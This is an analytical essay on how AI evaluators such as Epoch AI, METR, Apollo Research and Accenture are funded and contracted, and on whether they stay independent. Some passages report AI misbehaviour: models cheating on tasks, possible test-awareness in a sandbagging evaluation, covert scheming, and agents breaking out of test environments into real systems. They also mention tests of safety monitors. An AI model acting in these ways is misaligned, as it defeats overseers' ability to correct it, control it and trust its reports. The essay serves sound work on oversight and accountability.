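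Long-term funding can remove one reason for people to leave and let an organisation offer new staff a job that will still exist in three years, but it can't close the gap in pay, as METR's trouble with hiring shows. Government institutes can offer something closer to a professor's job security, which may partly make up for their lower salaries.

The evidence supports choosing evaluators by competition, as HHMI chose its investigators, and then funding them for five years or more, with reviewers who accept a failed test but not careless measurement. Funders would still need to check the quality of the work regularly, since an evaluator with secure money can become complacent. Few funders of AI evaluation have tried this combination, though Coefficient Giving's large general grants to Epoch AI come fairly close.

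Most evaluators will have to combine several smaller sources of funding to be financially secure, like the laboratories with more than one grant. This works only if the sources don't all end at the same time, and many evaluators share the same few donors. If an evaluator looks for a different kind of income, developers have the most money to spend on evaluations.

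## Evaluators paid by the developers they test: FrontierMath and OpenAI's assessor contracts

In 2024, Epoch AI turned to OpenAI for money to build FrontierMath, a mathematics test much harder than the ones AI models had already mastered. OpenAI paid for the test and in return owned the 300 core problems and could see nearly all the answers. The public learned of OpenAI's role only on the day the company announced a record score on the test.

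### Who paid for FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and settled on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A commenter on a forum post about the deal estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job adverts, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem.

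Open Philanthropy had given Epoch AI $4.1 million for general support in April 2024, so Epoch wasn't short of money for its usual work. But that kind of grant may not cover a large new project, and a developer willing to pay for the whole project can ask for a lot in return.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath. Each had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November and reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of it.

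To keep the problems from leaking, Epoch AI had the mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors. Many of the mathematicians assumed that no AI company would see their work.

Under the contract, OpenAI owned all 300 problems and could read the questions and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI planned to hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This let OpenAI, but not its rivals, practise on the test. Epoch AI told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it didn't name the company. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

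Epoch AI also needed permission to tell the public who its client was. It asked OpenAI before the November launch and got an answer shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score just above 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention who owned the problems or could see them. For the previous six weeks, readers had taken FrontierMath for a test that no developer had seen, but OpenAI had the answers when it reported the first impressive score.

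In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments and wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable part of the deal. He also blamed the contract, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch AI to keep quiet. But Epoch AI later said that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. OpenAI was responsible for keeping its name secret, but Epoch AI was at fault for not telling every mathematician that a developer was involved.

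The secrecy mattered most to mathematicians who worried about AI risk. Some of them probably thought they were helping to build a test that would warn of dangerous abilities, and would not have wanted to give a developer a new training target. Epoch AI relied on their goodwill, since mathematicians who can write such problems could earn more doing other work.

### What the answers were worth to OpenAI

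Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing, but one contributor doubted that even this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise.

A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a company is choosing between 20 ways of training a model. It can train a small model each way, test all 20, keep the method with the best score and repeat with variations on that method. After enough rounds, the company has tuned its methods to the test without training on any of the problems. Rivals that depend on Epoch AI to score a finished model get one result, too late to change how they trained it. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

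To guard against such tuning, Epoch AI planned a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model doing much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had would suggest tuning. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that the held-out set already existed. At about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it and that Epoch AI could not vouch for the o3 score until it had run its own test. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

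When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version on FrontierMath and got about 10%, which was lower than OpenAI's own score. Epoch AI explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had played no part in OpenAI's runs. It suggested that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and noted that OpenAI had tested an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Any of these could account for the gap, so it isn't evidence of cheating, but it does show that a developer's own score can be a poor guide to how the public version performs.

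Later results give a better idea of whether OpenAI gained from its access. The original problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI later added Tier 4, 50 harder problems that OpenAI also funded. The table gives scores for two OpenAI models, from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
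|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI had, the opposite of what one would expect if it had tuned its models to them. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But with only 53 solutions held back, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way. The comparison would therefore have revealed a large unfair advantage but could easily have missed a modest one.

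OpenAI had the questions in the held-out set for Tiers 1 to 3, so it could have hired mathematicians to solve them, although there is no sign that it did. For the held-out set in Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions.

Outsiders would probably have found many of FrontierMath's errors earlier if they had been able to see the problems. At launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its paid work for OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI may have paid for some of the checking.

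FrontierMath seemed likely to stay difficult for years, but it lost much of its value in less than two. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which draws partly on a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark, reports that Claude Fable had reached 90% by the summer of 2026 and that OpenAI's newest models scored slightly higher.

### What Epoch AI did differently afterwards

After the complaint, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to publish the same information. It now puts a notice about OpenAI's funding and access next to the FrontierMath results.

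Epoch AI also changed who owns the tests. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. For each one, Epoch AI has a program called a verifier that checks proposed solutions. Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot, and Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark. Any organisation can buy access to the verifiers, though at launch only OpenAI had done so, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

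This avoids most of the earlier trouble, because a client can't obtain answers that nobody knows. OpenAI can still run its models against the verifiers as often as it likes, and a model might find a solution that satisfies a badly written verifier without being interesting mathematics. Epoch AI therefore adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

Google DeepMind had a different arrangement with Epoch AI, which it engaged in 2026 to test its AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for mathematical research, on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI typed in the problems and collected the answers itself, and that the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. The score isn't directly comparable with earlier ones because Google didn't limit the system's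 computing, while Epoch AI's standard test stops a model after a million tokens.

Google and OpenAI were both clients of Epoch AI, but only OpenAI got the problems, so the fee alone can't explain the difference. Epoch AI had a finished test to offer Google, while OpenAI was paying for a test that did not yet exist and could ask for ownership as a condition. An evaluator has a much stronger bargaining position if it builds its tests without developers' money and then charges developers to take them.

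### Epoch AI's mixed income

Donors now give Epoch AI enough to do this. In 2026, besides the $22.7 million general grant in October, Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing and $2.7 million for a tracker of data centres. These grants make up about 98% of the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch AI lists for 2026. It could lose any of its commercial clients and carry on, but would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it. The grants also don't free it entirely from ties to developers, because Coefficient Giving's main donors put a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle.

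Epoch AI's clients include most of the leading developers. OpenAI paid for two projects in 2026, the data audit and the verifiers. Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025 and for the co-mathematician test. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also bought evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI discloses the clients and the subjects of the projects but not the prices, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000, so readers can't tell how much it depends on each client's money.

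Epoch AI has a policy of charging at least as much as consultants, and it puts any profit back into its work, mainly to subsidise its public research. Some of that research therefore depends indirectly on developers' fees, though the sums are probably small next to its grants. Having several rival clients also helps protect its independence, since Epoch AI would damage its business with Google if it were caught favouring OpenAI.

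Epoch AI's investments in AI and semiconductor stocks are harder to defend. It argues that gains on them would give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, staff and computing will become more expensive and the shares will probably have risen too. But Epoch AI also publishes results that investors read, and a string of impressive scores could raise the value of its savings. Though any one score would have a tiny effect, Epoch AI could still remove the doubt by listing what it owns or by holding a fund that tracks the whole market.

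People also move between evaluation and the industry. Besiroglu has since left to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that makes benchmarks, virtual work environments and training data for AI development, but remains a research adviser to Epoch AI. Writing a hard test takes much the same skills as writing good training tasks, and developers need far more training tasks than tests.

### OpenAI's standard terms, clause by clause

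OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) sets out the principles and some of the contract language the company uses with outside assessors. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, as direct payment, credits or cheaper model use, though some decline it. It also promises that no payment depends on the results, but this doesn't remove the pressure that comes from wanting repeat business.

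A paid assessor might test a version of a model without safeguards a month before the model's release and find that it gives detailed, accurate help with making a pathogen more dangerous. What the assessor could do next would depend on several clauses in its contract.

The first lets the assessor use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication. The assessor must not disclose confidential information, and must send everything to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI says elsewhere in the post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds and sets no deadline for an answer. OpenAI could therefore block the pathogen finding by refusing approval, or by not answering until the release was no longer news.

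The definition of confidential information also covers OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" and their outputs, including any work the assessor produced by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the assessor wants to publish. So before the release, the assessor can't publish its findings without OpenAI's written consent. If OpenAI cancels the release because of a serious finding, that finding stays confidential, and the public may never learn why the model didn't appear.

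Releasing the model doesn't fully lift this confidentiality, because the definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models. OpenAI never releases the version without safeguards, so results from that version apparently remain confidential after the product is on sale, even though they matter most for judging how dangerous the model could be. The assessor would have a stronger case for publishing results from the public version, but that version may have refused the requests.

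A separate confidentiality clause covers the assessor's work product and the terms of the contract. An assessor who publishes a thin report may therefore be unable to tell readers that the contract kept the rest out. The clause also forbids disclosure to others, and the published excerpts include no exception for an assessor who wants to warn a government voluntarily.

OpenAI also published language from what seems to be a different agreement, with milder terms. Researchers under that agreement may publish non-commercial work based on a model's public version without approval, and may disclose what a law or court requires. Their confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows about tenfold in that time, so the pathogen finding would by then concern an obsolete model.

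Despite these clauses, OpenAI has approved reports that contain awkward findings. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) highlights two. METR first measured a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then cut it to about six after human reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by cheating. Apollo Research, a British-founded evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. A company that wanted only reassuring reports would not have publicized either result. Still, outsiders see only the findings that OpenAI approved, and because the contracts are confidential, it is hard to know whether there were others.

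Working for OpenAI also makes evaluators better at their jobs. OpenAI advises them on how to draw out a model's full ability, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research read models' reasoning. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method, because few of them had the equipment to repeat the experiment. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest.

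An evaluator that learns testing methods from a client runs some risk of adopting methods that favor the client. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding software. Better tools raise scores. Higher scores on dangerous abilities mostly work against OpenAI's interest in looking safe, but higher scores on ordinary abilities are good advertising. An evaluator can protect itself by also testing with a set-up it chooses and publishing both results.

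### Evaluators that are companies

Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer doesn't want. Its best-known study, from December 2024, found that several leading models were capable of this when strongly nudged towards a goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By the end of 2024 it was working with developers and the UK institute, and with a large philanthropist to increase funding for the field, according to Apollo Research (2024).

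Apollo Research first operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money and handles administration for a project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. It said this was the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks from AI.

The change allows the company to sell shares to investors and offer them to staff, which METR cannot do, but its owners may expect a return. The directors have to weigh the public purpose against the owners' interests, but under American law generally only shareholders can sue if they don't. Since few organisations other than developers and governments buy tests for scheming, an investor hoping for growth would have a strong interest in good relations with OpenAI.

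Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, and in November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of its outside assessors.

Owners who refuse $5 billion are unlikely to distort a report for a fee. But OpenAI could make another offer, which gives the owners a reason to stay on good terms with it. Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover fees, shares and jobs. They should also require evaluators to disclose takeover talks with companies they assess.

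Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, works closely enough with developers that a member of Congress has asked about its part in an accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had acted on real systems outside their test environments. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic from the environments before 23 July, whether anyone had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them.

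The question implies that Irregular had some connection with the environments, but it doesn't establish that Irregular built them, connected them to the internet or was supposed to monitor them. Casar complained that Anthropic had failed to answer the question when he first asked it in August.

The gap in the public record is itself a problem. When a developer and a contractor run a test together, each can assume that the other is reading the logs. If Irregular's contract with Anthropic resembles the ones OpenAI published, Irregular may also need Anthropic's consent to explain what happened, even to defend itself.

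### Three dismissals over contact with an evaluator

An evaluator needs people inside the developer who will answer its questions, whether or not it takes a fee. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on its premises. They had two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With that much material and so little time, a knowledgeable contact at the company can save an investigator days.

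Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Korbak's account, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI gave a single reason, verbally and without details, which was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, and suggested that the real cause was months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

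Balesni said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that remaining employees would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

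OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries in full. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It declined to go into detail because it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation was of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

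The public evidence isn't enough to settle this. The researchers have given a specific account of what OpenAI told them, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the further breach was. But OpenAI would have legal reasons to stay silent even if it had a strong case, and employees can be sincere about safety and still break a reasonable rule on confidential information.

A cautious employee will now say less to METR than the rules allow, largely regardless of who is right. Employees know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, and that at least one says he wasn't told which words or documents were the problem. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and an OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

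### The new contracts of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The announcement instead presented the programme as support for OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

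| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitors | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of trained models | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
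| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can accidentally teach the model to cheat, so outsiders have good reason to examine this training. The assessors have access to material that outsiders seldom see, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

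Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the members of that assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the announcements. METR, which takes no fee, also got less access than it asked for.

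Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to hire such credible critics, but he insisted that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, and contract work is fine as long as nobody counts it as independent scrutiny.

Apollo Research's new terms on publication are clearly better than the clauses OpenAI published a year earlier. Apollo Research will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under these terms, the assessor in the pathogen example could at least have told readers that something important was missing. OpenAI can still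 remove the evidence behind a conclusion, leaving readers to take the conclusion on trust.

The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. It may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask to speak with others. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

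Employees on the list of approved staff can talk to Apollo Research without wondering whether the conversation is allowed. Korbak might have welcomed such a rule. But an engineer who isn't on the list and has noticed something alarming would have to let the company know before explaining it to the assessors. Few are likely to try this about six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

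## Three evaluators at Anthropic under three arrangements

Anthropic announced its outside evaluators about two months before OpenAI named its four assessors and, like OpenAI, offered each one different terms. Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting company. METR funds its own work at Anthropic. SecureBio reviews only one chapter of a report. Because the same developer made all three deals, the effect of the terms is easier to see, although the evaluators also differ in size and skill.

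The deals followed an essay that Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did.

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, on its computers. They can read internal documents, question staff and examine systems kept inside the company. This lets them check, for example, whether the software that monitors the developer's own AI agents covers all the important ones, and whether anyone reads its warnings. Inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding can also protect secrets better than remote testing, because the developer controls the machines on which outsiders see sensitive material. But embedded evaluators will come across more secrets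 by accident, and their questions take up employees' time.

### Accenture, paid by Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess whether they act as intended, and test their safeguards. Faculty has already tested models for other leading developers.

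Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice the UK institute's planned budget. At METR's 2024 spending of about $400,000 per employee, $200 million would pay for about 500 people.

That figure is an investment both companies "expect" to make, though, not a fee or a promise. They also describe its purpose differently. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity "in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture wrote that it would go to "AI safety", which could include much of what Anthropic already does and some of what Accenture sells. Neither description shows how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

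Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It had also proposed such funding in a policy document in June. The deal isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators.

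Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Amodei called the plan to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of Accenture developers "our largest ever deployment" (LexisNexis). The companies also planned joint products for banks, health care and government.

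Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue, which it could afford to lose. It would find it harder to publish a damaging report on Claude while its consultants were recommending Claude to hospitals. But Accenture also has a good reason to look for flaws, because its own clients would suffer from them. It might well find them and tell Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it would tell the public.

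Marc Warner, who leads the evaluators as Faculty's chief executive, is also chief technology officer of Accenture, which depends on Anthropic's technology. Accenture could reduce this conflict of interest by having Faculty's Anthropic team report to someone with no part in the Claude business.

### METR, paying its own way

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR pays for the work from donations.

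Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the neural network) are off limits, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. It worries about leaks of the architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors.

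The six on the embedded team also have to keep their work secret from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic but limits METR's expertise. Much of what an evaluator learns about catching a cheating model is useful at other developers, and METR can pass on only part of what these six people learn.

### SecureBio and the three tiers

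SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. It is unclear who is paying for the current review, since Reuters described the arrangement but not its funding. SecureBio discloses which of its assessments developers paid for, so the finished review should make this clear.

SecureBio has the least freedom of the three. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, which the table sets out.

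| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after the review. Accenture's place is less clear. In September Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, and Accenture was to be the first of them. In October it said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

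Under tier 3, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

Under the tiers, evaluators have to earn publication rights. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, since a careless newcomer could publish a secret that helps someone build a weapon. But a newcomer that wants promotion to tier 2 needs Anthropic to approve both its report and its promotion, which gives it two reasons to soften its criticism. Anthropic could keep the protection and remove much of the pressure by publishing its promotion criteria and letting someone else apply them.

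### How developers tried to control publication

METR's October terms were much better than those under discussion at the start of that month. Amodei's essay said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

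Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and chose what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts, and said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

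The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both precautions would protect real secrets but make the evaluation worse. For example, employees are less likely to describe a safety problem when a company observer is present.

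The negotiations also show that evaluators have some bargaining power. Anthropic had publicly promised independent scrutiny, and it needed evaluators whom critics would respect. METR could have refused to take part, and an announcement with Accenture alone would have been less convincing. Refusing would have been easier for METR because it didn't need Anthropic's money. A small company whose largest client was Anthropic would have found it harder to insist on the same terms.

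### Two standards of independence

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". More than 200 had signed by mid-October. As minimum conditions on ownership and money, the signatories asked that frontier AI companies not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator have no other significant commercial business with them, and that it accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. They also asked for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

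| Condition in the letter | Accenture | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by a developer | Met | Met | Met |
| No other significant commercial business with developers | Not met | Met, though developers give it free model use | Probably met |
| No payment that depends on findings | No sign of a breach | Met | No sign of a breach |
| Control over its findings | Probably not met | Mostly met, subject to redaction | Not met |
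| Broad access | Promised, but details unsettled | Met, with stated exceptions | Not met |

Accenture clearly fails the test on other business. Its work with Anthropic would be enough to fail it, and a week before the December announcement it had also made a deal with OpenAI to train large numbers of Accenture staff on ChatGPT. The letter's condition on payment is easier to meet but does less good, because an evaluator paid a flat fee may still want repeat business.

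SecureBio seems to be financially independent of Anthropic. It has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic contributed, but that was a research grant and probably not the kind of business the signatories had in mind. The main limit on its independence is that Anthropic could refuse to let it publish.

The evaluators who issued these conditions have an interest in who qualifies. A ban on other significant business rules out most big consulting firms and favours specialist non-profits such as METR. The ban may still be right, since accountants have learned to worry about firms that sell consulting to the companies they audit. But it would also exclude the organisations best able to supply hundreds of staff quickly.

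The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's arrangement does best on all three, because METR takes no fee, has broad access and can disclose when Anthropic redacts something. SecureBio's narrow access may be enough for the one chapter it is reviewing, so the approval rule is the more serious problem. Accenture's access and transparency are hard to judge until its reporting terms are public.

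METR's good result under AEF-1 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because METR's staff helped write the standard. Bak-Coleman found gaps in the standard on donors' stakes in AI companies and evaluators' recent jobs, the points on which METR is most open to criticism. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

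Anthropic's own test, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole meets the financial condition, because Anthropic's fee is almost certainly a small part of its revenue. Its operational independence is less clear, because tens of thousands of its developers are due to work with Claude Code.

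### Can six people check Anthropic?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access also get as many documents as an employee, and would spend most of their time keeping up with them.

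After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude review more closely. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 60 working years to read the flagged ones alone. With this many transcripts, outside evaluators have to rely on samples, on software, or on AI models that may have the same flaws as the ones under review.

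A small team can still find serious problems, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March showed. In October, METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitors, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. Tests like these can prove that a safeguard fails, but not that the safeguards nobody had time to test will work. Readers may assume that an embedded team's report covered everything.

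Outside evaluators can also be useful before they have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while preparing material for METR, and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's involvement led Anthropic to check its own work more carefully.

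More staff would help METR, but it struggles to hire even with plenty of money, while Accenture employs about 799,000 people. Anthropic may therefore end up with a small evaluator and a much larger one that sells Anthropic's products. Accenture could do routine testing and METR could check samples of it, but METR would need access to Accenture's work.

### Can Anthropic choose its own examiners?

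Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away, whereas Anthropic chose all three of its evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not specify how evaluators should work, and President Trump called it only "morally binding".

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood gave an example in their report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but wrote that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

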